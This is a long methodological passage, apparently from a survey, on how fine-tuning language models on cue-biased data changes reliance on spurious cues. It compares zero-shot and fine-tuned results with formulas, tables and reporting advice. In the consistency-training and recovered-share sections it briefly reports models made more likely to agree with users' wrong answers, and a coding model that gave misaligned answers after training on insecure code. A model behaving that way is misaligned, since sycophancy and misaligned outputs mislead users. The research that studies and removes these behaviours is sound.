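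R_after = R_start + k (R_data − R_instruction).

R_start is the starting model's reliance under the plain prompt, and R_instruction is its reliance with the instruction. R_data is the level of reliance that best fits the training labels, and k is the share of the training's effect that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

Suppose the starting reliance is 5 points, the best-fitting level is 80 and k is 0.8. If an instruction has no effect on the starting model, training raises reliance under the plain prompt to 5 + 0.8 × 75, or 65 points. If the instruction raises the starting model's reliance to 45 points, training raises reliance under the plain prompt to only 5 + 0.8 × 35, or 33 points. If the instruction alone raised reliance to 80, training would add nothing.

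The formula simplifies the real process. It assumes that training reaches the best possible fit, and k may differ between instructions. Wichers and colleagues offer the formula as intuition and don't expect it to predict accurately in every case.

R_instruction requires no training, so it may offer a quick way to compare prompts before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues gave the starting model each of nine prompts and measured its reliance gap. They then trained with each prompt and measured accuracy. The correlation between the gap and accuracy was 0.90, so the prompts that widened the gap most in the starting model tended to produce the highest accuracy after training.

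The correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only nine prompts. If the prompts were independent, its 95 percent interval would run from about 0.6 to 0.98. Three of the prompts (the plain one and the ones about food and shoe size) don't mention ambiance, so they should neither widen the gap nor protect the model. Including them can produce a high correlation even if the test ranks the other six poorly. In three experiments on other unwanted habits, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69.

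The test also needs a starting model that follows instructions. In a programming experiment with a base model, none of the inoculation instructions elicited the unwanted behaviour before training, so the researchers couldn't use the test to choose between them. Some of those instructions worked well in training anyway.

### Other topics and a larger model

Wichers and colleagues' filtered reviews contain no counterexamples, and the tags name the cue. Zhou and colleagues studied less artificial conditions. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small classifier, and Llama 2 7B on original datasets, where topics correlate with labels to varying degrees, and on versions filtered by topic.

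Their measure is closely related to the reliance gap. For each label, they subtract accuracy on texts without the topic from accuracy on texts with it, and then subtract the result for the negative label from the result for the positive one. In the notation used earlier, this is

[a(1, 1) − a(1, 0)] − [a(0, 1) − a(0, 0)] = 2G,

so for two labels the score is twice the reliance gap. It is positive if mentioning the topic makes a positive answer more likely. For five labels, they average the differences over all pairs of labels. The table gives the score after training on the original data and then on the filtered data, which kept only positive texts for these six topics.

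| Topic | DistilBERT | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Food (restaurants) | −0.7 → 14.9 | 3.0 → 3.7 |
| Service (restaurants) | −0.3 → 13.1 | −3.4 → 3.1 |
| Ambiance (restaurants) | −0.9 → 7.0 | 0.4 → 1.4 |
| Colour (shoes) | 1.4 → 15.0 | 3.9 → 7.9 |
| Style (shoes) | 11.6 → 13.7 | 16.0 → 17.3 |
| Music (films) | 12.1 → 8.3 | 5.4 → 6.7 |

Zhou and colleagues tested twelve topics in sentiment datasets. For each model, filtering moved the score in the expected direction for eleven of them. The average shift was 6.3 points for DistilBERT and 1.8 for Llama 2, so the same biased data had much less effect on the larger model.

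Besides size, the training method is another possible reason for the difference. The researchers updated all of DistilBERT's weights but trained Llama 2 with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additions to them. Like the penalty that Utama and colleagues used, this may keep a model closer to its starting behaviour. Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size as Llama 2 7B, lost considerable accuracy in the experiment with tagged reviews, so how visible the cue is may matter as much as the size of the model.

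Filtering can also lower accuracy without adding much reliance on the cue. After training on the reviews filtered by food, Llama 2 was 10 points less accurate on texts that mention food and 12 points less accurate on those that don't, while its bias score rose by less than one point. The filtered dataset is smaller and has a different mix of review scores, and either difference could have made the model worse at the task.

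Zhou and colleagues didn't test either model before fine-tuning. The scores after training on the original data can't serve as a clean-data baseline either, because topics such as film music already correlated strongly with positive labels in that data. This may be why DistilBERT's score for music was already high before filtering and why filtering didn't raise it.

The "style" scores may have little to do with training. GPT-3.5, which the researchers prompted with eight balanced examples but did not fine-tune, scored 11.6 on the same shoe reviews, the same as DistilBERT after training on the original data. People who mention style may write clearer praise and vaguer complaints, which would produce a difference in any model that reads the reviews. Testing Llama 2 zero-shot would have helped show how much of its 16 points came from fine-tuning.

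### Three training methods

The experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the answers in the data. Developers also train models on preferences between answers. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) includes two such methods in its comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from answers marked individually as good or bad.

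The researchers trained three instruction-tuned Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on data in which either 10 or 90 percent of the examples contained a spurious pattern. Most of the tasks require written answers rather than a choice of label, so the results bear on classification only indirectly. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of the nine patterns, first at 10 percent spuriousness and then at 90 percent.

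| Task and pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct answers all between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Questions about a passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a passage: answers come from its last part | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
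| Questions about a passage: preferred answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

More biased data did not always lower accuracy. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell 36 points when nearly all the preferred answers were "no answer", but rose 10 points when the mathematics answers were limited to small numbers. Adding a date or a common word had little effect with any method. A model can write an unnecessary date and still answer correctly, so accuracy alone can't show whether it learned the pattern. Counting dates in the answers would have been a more direct test.

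Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods can be relatively robust in mathematics, and that supervised fine-tuning does better on questions about a passage. However, the preference methods may have been less affected by the bias because they changed the models less. They each made one pass through the data, while supervised fine-tuning made three, with a learning rate about seven times that of DPO and four times that of KTO.

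The results on passages support this. At 10 percent spuriousness, average accuracy for all four patterns tested was between 30.5 and 31.1 percent with DPO and between 30.2 and 31.1 percent with KTO. Four different training sets would be unlikely to produce such similar results if they had changed the model much. The comparison doesn't include the models' accuracies before training, which would show whether this is right. If the Llama models also scored about 31 percent before training, the "robustness" of DPO would mostly be a lack of learning.

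### The restaurant reviews in seven models

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, rebuilt the ambiance experiment with seven open models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained on 2,019 filtered reviews and tested on 4,279 counterexamples. In their example prompt, the model must give the sentiment as a number and gets no list of aspects, so it would have to recognise from the text that a review mentions ambiance.

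On these counterexamples, they measured how often a model's score follows the pattern in the training data. A model that ignores the cue will still follow the pattern some of the time. If following means giving a 3 or 4 when a review mentions ambiance and a lower score when it doesn't, random scores from 0 to 4 would follow the pattern for 40 percent of the reviews that mention ambiance and 60 percent of those that don't. Interpreting the rate after training therefore requires knowing the rate before training, which Africa and Mani's description of the experiment does not give.

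The missing figure also makes it hard to assess Africa and Mani's exclusion rule. They left out runs in which the first round of training failed to induce the unwanted behaviour, but they set no numerical threshold for failure. The rule makes sense for their main question of how further training affects a model that already has the behaviour. It would be a problem for anyone estimating how often biased data produces reliance, because that estimate has to count the failed runs.

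For the restaurant reviews, the exclusion rule seems to have removed few or no models. Five smaller models with five random seeds each, plus two 70-billion-parameter models with one seed each, make 27 biased models. The 25 smaller ones should yield five runs each with the main group of follow-up methods, or 125 in total, and the researchers completed 123. Excluding even one of these models would have removed five runs. Either biased training induced the behaviour nearly every time, or the standard for success was low.

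### Training the cue out again

Africa and Mani then tested whether consistency training, which rewards a model for giving outputs that are consistent with each other and usually needs no human labels, changes what a biased model has learned. In one version, the model writes three answers to each prompt and trains on the one to which it assigns the highest probability. In another, it revises a first draft and trains on the revision.

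Five methods of this kind barely changed how often the restaurant-review models followed the cue. The rate fell by 0.3 points on average, and across all runs, including those with two other methods, it fell about as often as it rose. The same five methods had clearer effects on other behaviors. For example, most of them made the models more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer.

One would expect little change because the second-stage reviews appear to come from the same filtered set as the training reviews. The 2,019 training reviews were half of that set of 4,038, and in the other half the cue still points to the correct label. A model that relies on ambiance would label most of those reviews correctly, and training on its own answers would not reduce that reliance.

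The other two methods train a model to respond to a prompt containing a biasing cue as it would if the cue were absent. The method that compares written answers lowered the rate of following the cue by an average of 13.2 points, while the one that compares the model's internal activations raised it by an average of 9.5. With 20 runs each, neither result was consistent enough to rule out chance.

The drop of 13.2 points might not mean that the model uses the reviews better. Averaged over all the behaviours in the study, models trained with this method scored 25.7 percent on MMLU, close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options. Models trained with the five other methods scored 52 to 53 percent. A model that has lost much of its general ability may stop following the cue because it no longer does the task.

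Fine-tuning is more likely to reduce reliance on a cue when the cue no longer predicts the label in the new data. Zhou and colleagues tried this by balancing the labels of texts that mention a topic. They either discarded some texts from the more common class or had ChatGPT add the topic to texts from the rarer class. For eight topics where DistilBERT had shown a bias, the average size of the score fell from 4.9 points with the original data to 3.4 with discarding and 2.7 with added texts.

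Some of that drop could be due to chance, since the researchers had picked topics with high scores, and high scores tend to fall when someone repeats a noisy measurement. Adding texts also had uneven effects on Llama 2, lowering its score for shoe style from 16.0 to 11.4 but raising its score for film music from 5.4 to 8.0.

The added texts can also change more than whether a topic is mentioned. In one example, ChatGPT had to add a mention of food to a negative review of a zoo without changing the sentiment. It wrote that the only food was at a small cafe with limited choices. The new review weakens the correlation between food and positive labels, but it does so with a complaint about the food, which a model should take into account anyway. A neutral remark, such as where the cafe was, would have better taught the model that a mention of food alone does not predict the label.

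## How to compare zero-shot and fine-tuned results

Fine-tuning on biased data can make a model better at a task while also making it rely more on the cue. In this invented example, the two changes nearly cancel on the reversed set:

| | Aligned | Reversed | Average | Reliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.05 |
| After biased fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

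Reversed accuracy fell by only 0.05, which looks like a minor side effect, but the reliance gap grew from 0.05 to 0.40. Reversed accuracy equals the average minus half the gap, so its change is

0.125 − ½ × 0.35 = −0.05.

Reversed accuracy can even rise while the gap grows, as in the earlier example of an inoculated model.

A simple model separates the two changes. Suppose the content of a text adds *m* to the log-odds of a correct answer. The cue adds *s* when it points to the correct label and subtracts *s* when it points to a wrong one. If the model answers at random according to the resulting probabilities, then

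m = ½ [logit(A_aligned) + logit(A_reversed)]

s = ½ [logit(A_aligned) − logit(A_reversed)],

where logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]. In the example, fine-tuning raises *m* from 0.30 to 1.10 and *s* from 0.10 to 1.10. Content and cue now have equal weight, so the model can only guess when they disagree. Real models usually give the likeliest label instead of answering at random, so these weights are only a rough guide.

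Part of the improvement may be unrelated to understanding the texts. Suppose a quarter of the starting model's answers in each set contained no readable label, and the researchers counted these as errors. The model was then right on 80 percent of its readable answers in the aligned set and 73 percent in the reversed set. If fine-tuning made every answer readable, accuracy on readable reversed answers fell from 73 to 50 percent, a much larger drop than the overall one from 55 to 50. Learning the rating scale can hide damage in the same way. A starting model may understand a complaint but give the review a 1 where most raters gave a 2, and labelled examples correct this regardless of what they teach about the cue.

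### Correcting for chance

Accuracies on different test sets are hard to compare when the tasks have different numbers of labels. Random guessing gets a third of MultiNLI pairs right but half of HANS pairs. A common correction expresses accuracy as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

The table applies this to results from Utama and colleagues, who tested RoBERTa-large zero-shot and after fine-tuning on 512 MultiNLI examples per label. All figures are percentages.

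| | MultiNLI | Corrected | HANS | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1 | 27 | 62.6 | 25 |
| Fine-tuned | 84.3 | 76 | 54.8 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned with weight penalty | 82.7 | 74 | 60.2 | 20 |
| Fine-tuned with 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 65 | 61.6 | 23 |
| Fine-tuned with a new output layer | 81.4 | 72 | 52.6 | 5 |

Half the HANS pairs are entailed, so chance accuracy is 50 percent whether a model guesses between two labels or among three that researchers then merge into two. The corrected HANS figure is the same as the separation used earlier for the Shortcut Suite results.

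Utama and colleagues noted that the zero-shot model did better on HANS than on ordinary pairs, but its corrected scores on the two are about equal. They made the same observation about the Scramble Test, and that one may still hold after correction. If that test's two labels are equally common, the corrected scores are 29 percent on the Scramble Test and 25 percent on ordinary SNLI pairs.

The main conclusion still holds after the correction and becomes clearer. Before fine-tuning, the model was about as far above chance on HANS as on MultiNLI. Fine-tuning nearly tripled its margin above chance on MultiNLI and cut its margin on HANS by more than half. The weight penalty still prevented 69 percent of the HANS loss, because the correction multiplies all HANS differences by the same factor.

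The correction does change one ranking. Utama and colleagues averaged each model's MultiNLI and HANS accuracies, which put ordinary fine-tuning (69.5 percent) slightly ahead of freezing 18 layers (69.1 percent). After the correction, freezing 18 layers is slightly ahead, 44 percent to 43, because HANS has less room than MultiNLI between chance and a perfect score, so each point on it counts for more. Both differences are too small for either ranking to mean much.

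The same formula doesn't work for the PAWS results, which are F1 scores. F1 has no single chance level because it depends on how often a model guesses each label. If 30 percent of the pairs are duplicates, flipping a coin gives an F1 score of 37.5 for the duplicate label, and calling every pair a duplicate gives 46, so a model that followed only word overlap would beat random guessing. Comparing models on PAWS requires separate accuracies for duplicates and non-duplicates.

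### Five reference points

Chance is only one of the results that a fine-tuned model should be compared with. The next table lists five such results for the restaurant reviews. The first two rows follow from the design of the test, and the others are invented. As in the experiment by Wichers and colleagues, accuracy is an average over the five possible scores.

| | Aligned | Reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
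| Chance | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Cue-only classifier | 40% | 0% | 40 |
| Starting model | 54% | 50% | 4 |
| Biased training | 80% | 55% | 25 |
| Clean-data reference | 77% | 75% | 2 |

The cue-only classifier uses only whether a review mentions ambiance. It might answer 3 for reviews that mention it and 1 for the rest, which is correct for two of the five scores in the aligned set and never correct in the reversed set. Its gap between the two sets is 40 points, compared with 25 for the biased model. The biased model relies heavily on the cue, but it gets more than half of the reversed reviews right, so it must also be using their content.

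The clean-data reference isolates the effect of the correlation only if the clean data have the same number of examples and the same mix of scores as the biased data. The reference can also have a gap, because removing a correlation from the fine-tuning data doesn't necessarily remove the model's existing reliance on it.

In natural language inference, a cue-only classifier can score well above chance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, on SNLI. The model got 89.4 percent right with both sentences and 61.6 percent right with only the hypothesis, although the hypothesis alone can't determine whether the premise entails it. Always giving the most common label would get 33.3 percent right.

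The extra 28 points come largely from the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. An easy way to contradict "A boy in a large pool" is to write "Nobody is in a pool". Every training hypothesis that contains "nobody is" has the label "contradiction", as do 85 percent of those that contain "a cat".

Román Jaimes argues that 61.6 percent should therefore replace 33.3 percent as the baseline, and that a score between the two probably reflects spurious correlations. This is reasonable for a model trained on SNLI, but not for a zero-shot model. RoBERTa-large scored 49.7 percent on SNLI before Utama and colleagues fine-tuned it. It had no SNLI labels to teach it that "a cat" suggests contradiction, and it did better than chance on the Scramble Test, where word overlap does not help. The hypothesis-only score is best treated as a measure of how much a model could gain from the cues if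 it had learned them.

Another way to deal with these cues is to build pairs of examples that share a hypothesis but have different correct labels. Román Jaimes made such pairs by having a language model edit the premise. A model gets credit only if it labels both versions correctly. A hypothesis-only classifier gives both versions the same label and scores zero, while random guessing among three labels scores 11 percent. Training on a mix of these pairs and ordinary examples raised this consistency score from 63.5 to 81.0 percent, and accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples was 88.4 percent.

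These pairs would be a questionable test for some zero-shot models. GPT-5 mini wrote the edits, and a pair stayed in the set only if a panel of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved it unanimously. The set is therefore less likely to include pairs that those two models misjudge, which would give the two models an advantage over a fine-tuned classifier.

### How much of the loss a method recovers

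Wichers and colleagues say that their best training instruction made up for most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. The share recovered is

R = (A_method − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased),

with all three accuracies measured on the reversed set. If biased training gives 55 percent, clean training 75 percent and the method 71 percent, then R is 16/20, or 80 percent.

This share becomes unstable when biased training does little harm, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the three accuracies have independent standard errors σ_m, σ_c and σ_b, and D is the denominator, the standard error of R is approximately

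SE(R) = (1/D) √[σ_m² + R² σ_c² + (1 − R)² σ_b²].

With standard errors of 1.5 points and a loss of 20 points, the recovered share of 80 percent has a standard error of about 10 points. If the loss were 4 points, the standard error would be 49 points, and the 95 percent interval would run from below zero to well over 100 percent. The approximation used to calculate these standard errors is also unreliable when the loss isn't clearly different from zero. In that case, it is better to report the difference in accuracy instead of the ratio.

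The formula doesn't use the starting model. The 69 percent for the weight penalty on HANS is a different quantity because it is measured against the model's accuracy before training instead of a clean-data reference, which that experiment lacked.

A high recovered share can also come from better task skill, so researchers should calculate the same share for the reliance gap:

R_G = (G_biased − G_method) / (G_biased − G_clean).

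Suppose a method damages the model so badly that it gets 40 percent right on both sets. Using the gaps from the table, R_G is 25/23, or 109 percent, which on its own looks like a complete fix. But reversed accuracy fell from 55 to 40 percent, so R is −75 percent.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports both sides of this trade-off for a different kind of unwanted learning. Fine-tuning a coding model on insecure code made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The paper's method removed all of these answers and kept 98 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task.

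Another control is to apply the method to clean data, because people often don't know whether their own data contain a strong cue. Wichers and colleagues did this with their inoculation instructions and found no significant loss of performance.

### Accuracy on other datasets

Most published comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning don't isolate a cue. Researchers fine-tune a model on one dataset and test it on others, where the topics, the wording and the annotators all differ. They call test data from the training dataset in-distribution and data from the others out-of-distribution.

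Models that do better in-distribution usually do better out-of-distribution too. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model has under such a shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. To calculate it, researchers fit a line to a group of baseline models on the logit scale:

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w × logit(ordinary accuracy) + b.

A model's effective robustness is its actual shifted accuracy minus its predicted shifted accuracy. In an invented case with w = 1 and b = −1, a zero-shot model with 60 percent ordinary accuracy has a predicted shifted accuracy of 36 percent. If it actually gets 50 percent, its effective robustness is 14 points. A fine-tuned model with 90 percent ordinary accuracy and 77 percent shifted accuracy matches its predicted shifted accuracy almost exactly, so its effective robustness is about zero. But it is still 27 points more accurate than the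 zero-shot model on the shifted data, and most users would prefer it.

The measure comes from image classification. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image model CLIP, gives an intuitive reason to expect zero-shot models to do well on it: a model that hasn't trained on a distribution shouldn't be able to exploit patterns that hold only there. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75 percent. However, the argument applies only to patterns peculiar to one dataset, not to cues a model learned in its earlier training.

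In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 language models. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the training dataset and 15 other question-answering datasets to test performance under distribution shift. Among models with similar SQuAD scores, those that answered zero-shot or from examples in the prompt scored clearly higher on the other datasets than fine-tuned models did. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted model by more than 10 points on SQuAD but did about equally well on the other datasets.

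For GPT-style models, effective robustness decreased as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. LoRA and similar methods that train few weights were no more robust than full fine-tuning, which is some evidence against the idea that LoRA protected Llama 2 in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. But these results come from shifts between question-answering datasets, which are very different from a filtered sentiment cue.

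The trend did not hold on SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with web search results. Of the prompted models, only GPT-J and the largest OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, had extra robustness on it. Awadalla and colleagues had only one training run for most models, so the position of any single model is less certain than the overall pattern.

A more basic objection is that the ordinary test set, SQuAD, is in-distribution for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD but not for a zero-shot model. A zero-shot model may lose points on SQuAD only because it hasn't learned how long the answers should be. Its low SQuAD score then lowers its predicted score on every other dataset, and the model seems robust when it exceeds that prediction.

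*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows with image models that the choice of predictor can reverse which models seem more robust. It compares models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of photos with captions. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the predictor, but the ImageNet models did when the predictor was YFCC accuracy.

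They predict accuracy on the shifted test set from accuracy on both ordinary test sets at once. In another comparison, ImageNet models seemed 3.9 points more robust than expected on a variant of the CIFAR-10 image dataset when CIFAR-10 accuracy was the only predictor. Adding ImageNet accuracy reduced this to 0.6 points. The apparent advantage of zero-shot CLIP models also shrank. This correction is hard to make for a current chat model because it requires a test set that matches the model's training data, and researchers usually don't know what those data were.

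### Where zero-shot prompting won and lost

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares prompting and fine-tuning on the BOSS benchmark, which has five tasks, each with one training dataset and three others for testing under distribution shift. The paper includes T5-3B both zero-shot and after fine-tuning, along with several prompted models. The table gives accuracies in percent for the three classification tasks, with the dataset used for fine-tuning listed first in each group.

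| Dataset | T5-3B zero-shot | T5-3B fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment** | | | |
| Amazon | 84.6 | 90.6 | 85.6 |
| DynaSent | 33.6 | 51.1 | 74.5 |
| SemEval | 34.3 | 50.9 | 68.3 |
| SST | 37.7 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| **Toxicity** | | | |
| Civil Comments | 21.0 | 86.3 | 76.1 |
| AdvCivil | 75.9 | 60.8 | 80.6 |
| Implicit Hate | 40.7 | 63.1 | 52.7 |
| ToxiGen | 44.0 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
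| **Natural language inference** | | | |
| MultiNLI | 35.4 | 90.6 | 68.8 |
| ANLI | 33.5 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| ContractNLI | 46.3 | 44.6 | 50.8 |
| WANLI | 37.2 | 65.2 | 49.0 |

Fine-tuned T5-3B beat zero-shot GPT-3.5 Turbo on all three training datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo won on seven of the other nine, by a wide margin on DynaSent, SemEval and AdvCivil but by less than a point on ANLI. In question answering, it beat fine-tuned T5-3B on SearchQA, 64.4 to 34.8, and lost on NewsQA, 47.7 to 66.4. It did badly at finding names of people and organisations in text, where a much smaller fine-tuned model beat it on all four datasets.

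These results help someone choose a system, but they are weak evidence of what fine-tuning does to a model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and T5-3B also differ in size, pretraining and instruction tuning, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the gap between their scores. Comparing T5-3B before and after fine-tuning avoids that problem, but the model could hardly do the tasks before fine-tuning. Its classification scores were identical to two decimal places with and without examples in the prompt, which suggests that it largely ignored the input. Its score of 84.6 percent on Amazon reviews is probably only because most of the reviews are positive.

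The toxicity results also depend on how common toxic comments are. T0-3B, an early instruction-tuned model, got 10.6 percent right on Civil Comments and 80.9 percent on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B with examples in the prompt got 89.7 and 20.2 percent. On each dataset the two scores add up to about 100 percent, as they would if T0-3B labeled nearly everything toxic and LLaMA-7B labeled nearly everything non-toxic. If so, about 10 percent of the comments in Civil Comments and about 80 percent of those in AdvCivil are toxic.

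The change in label mix between Civil Comments and AdvCivil could by itself explain why fine-tuned T5-3B's accuracy drops from 86.3 to 60.8 percent. A classifier that recognised 53 percent of toxic comments and 90 percent of harmless ones in both datasets would have the same two scores. Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that, across their fine-tuned models, higher accuracy on Civil Comments went with lower accuracy on AdvCivil, and they suggest that models had come to rely on spurious correlations that the altered comments lack. Testing whether spurious cues played any part in T5-3B's drop requires separate accuracies for toxic and harmless comments.

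The amount of fine-tuning can change the result too. In natural language inference, accuracy under distribution shift in BOSS first fell as MultiNLI accuracy rose, and then rose with it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues suggest that models first learn to detect word overlap and later learn the task. RoBERTa-large fits this pattern. It did far better on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS when Bandel and colleagues trained it on all of MultiNLI than when Utama and colleagues trained it on 512 examples per label. A zero-shot model could therefore beat a lightly fine-tuned version of itself and lose to a fully fine-tuned one.

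### Separating difficulty from the cue

Lower accuracy on a shifted dataset may just mean that the dataset is harder. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) found a way to separate a dataset's difficulty from the effect of the shift. They compared fine-tuned RoBERTa models with LLaMA models and their instruction-tuned Alpaca versions, both given examples in the prompt. The datasets included MultiNLI, paired with HANS and ANLI, and Quora question pairs, paired with PAWS.

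They corrected all scores for chance, then fitted a line through the origin to predict a model's score on the adversarial dataset from its score on the ordinary one. A slope of 1 means models do equally well on both, and a slope of 0 means their skill doesn't carry over at all. The prompted models' slopes were significantly closer to 1 than the fine-tuned models', and those of the instruction-tuned models were slightly closer still, but the prompted models were less accurate overall.

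The same ratio can be calculated for a single model before and after fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-large in the experiment by Utama and colleagues, the corrected HANS score was 0.95 times the corrected MultiNLI score before and 0.13 times after. Since both ratios come from one model with one prompt, differences between models can't explain the drop.

Weber and colleagues then kept the adversarial test items and varied only whether the models learned from ordinary or adversarial examples, so test difficulty was the same in both conditions. The prompted models did almost equally well with either kind of example, so part of their earlier shortfall had come from the harder test items. The fine-tuned models did much worse after learning from ordinary data. This remaining shortfall is better evidence that they had learned cues from that data, though adversarial examples also teach a model about the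 unusual sentences in the test.

The study is limited as evidence about zero-shot baselines because all its prompts contained labelled examples. The largest prompted model also had 65 billion parameters, far more than RoBERTa. The results support the claim that a few examples in a prompt do less harm than thousands in training, but they don't show how the same model would behave when prompted and when fine-tuned.

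### Comparisons from 2026

On ordinary test sets, the best zero-shot systems have nearly caught up with fine-tuned classifiers in some tasks. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compared zero-shot systems, including GPT-6 Luna and OpenAI Decisions, with encoders (models that turn a text into vectors for classification) fine-tuned on the same datasets. The three leading zero-shot systems scored 0 to 2.6 points below the fine-tuned encoder under nearly every reasonable way of averaging the results. The encoder led clearly, by 1.3 to 2.2 points, when each dataset was weighted by its number of test texts, but under other weightings it was uncertain which did better.

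The emotion datasets have no reversed sets, so the comparison can't show how much of such a lead comes from cues that the training and test data share.

Zero-shot use can be better than fine-tuning when the training data come from elsewhere. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found this for models that rate other models' answers in several languages. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model slightly improved its conciseness and readability ratings but worsened its factuality ratings. An average over all criteria would have hidden this difference.

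How researchers choose the prompt also affects the comparison. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* cites earlier work showing that results from a few labelled examples look too good when researchers select the model with a large labelled development set. A zero-shot result also looks too good if the researcher picked the prompt from fifty candidates by testing each on 2,000 labelled reviews, because that choice relied on labelled data even though the model was given no examples.

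### What to report

Using the same test items before and after fine-tuning makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose reversed accuracy falls from 55 to 50 percent on 400 reviews. If each model were tested on a separate sample of 400, the standard error of the difference would be 3.5 points. When both are tested on the same reviews, the difference depends only on the reviews where they disagree. If the starting model alone is right on 60 reviews and the fine-tuned model alone on 40, the standard error is 2.5 points. Neither standard error includes the variation between training runs, which takes several runs to measure.

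A report that compares zero-shot and fine-tuned results should meet these conditions:

- The starting model, the biased model and the clean-data reference are versions of one model. They receive the same prompt and the same test items, and one procedure reads all their answers. If a fine-tuned model needs a different prompt, the report gives the starting model's results with both.
- Results cover several reasonable prompts and several training seeds, with the spread for each. The report says how the researchers chose the prompts and how many labelled examples they used to do so.
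- All four combinations of label and cue appear separately, with the number of texts and unreadable answers in each. For more than two labels, the report gives accuracy for every label with and without the cue.
- The report states what researchers know about the model's earlier exposure to the task, including any datasets of the same type in its instruction data and whether the test items were public before its training ended. If the developer hasn't disclosed this, the report says so.
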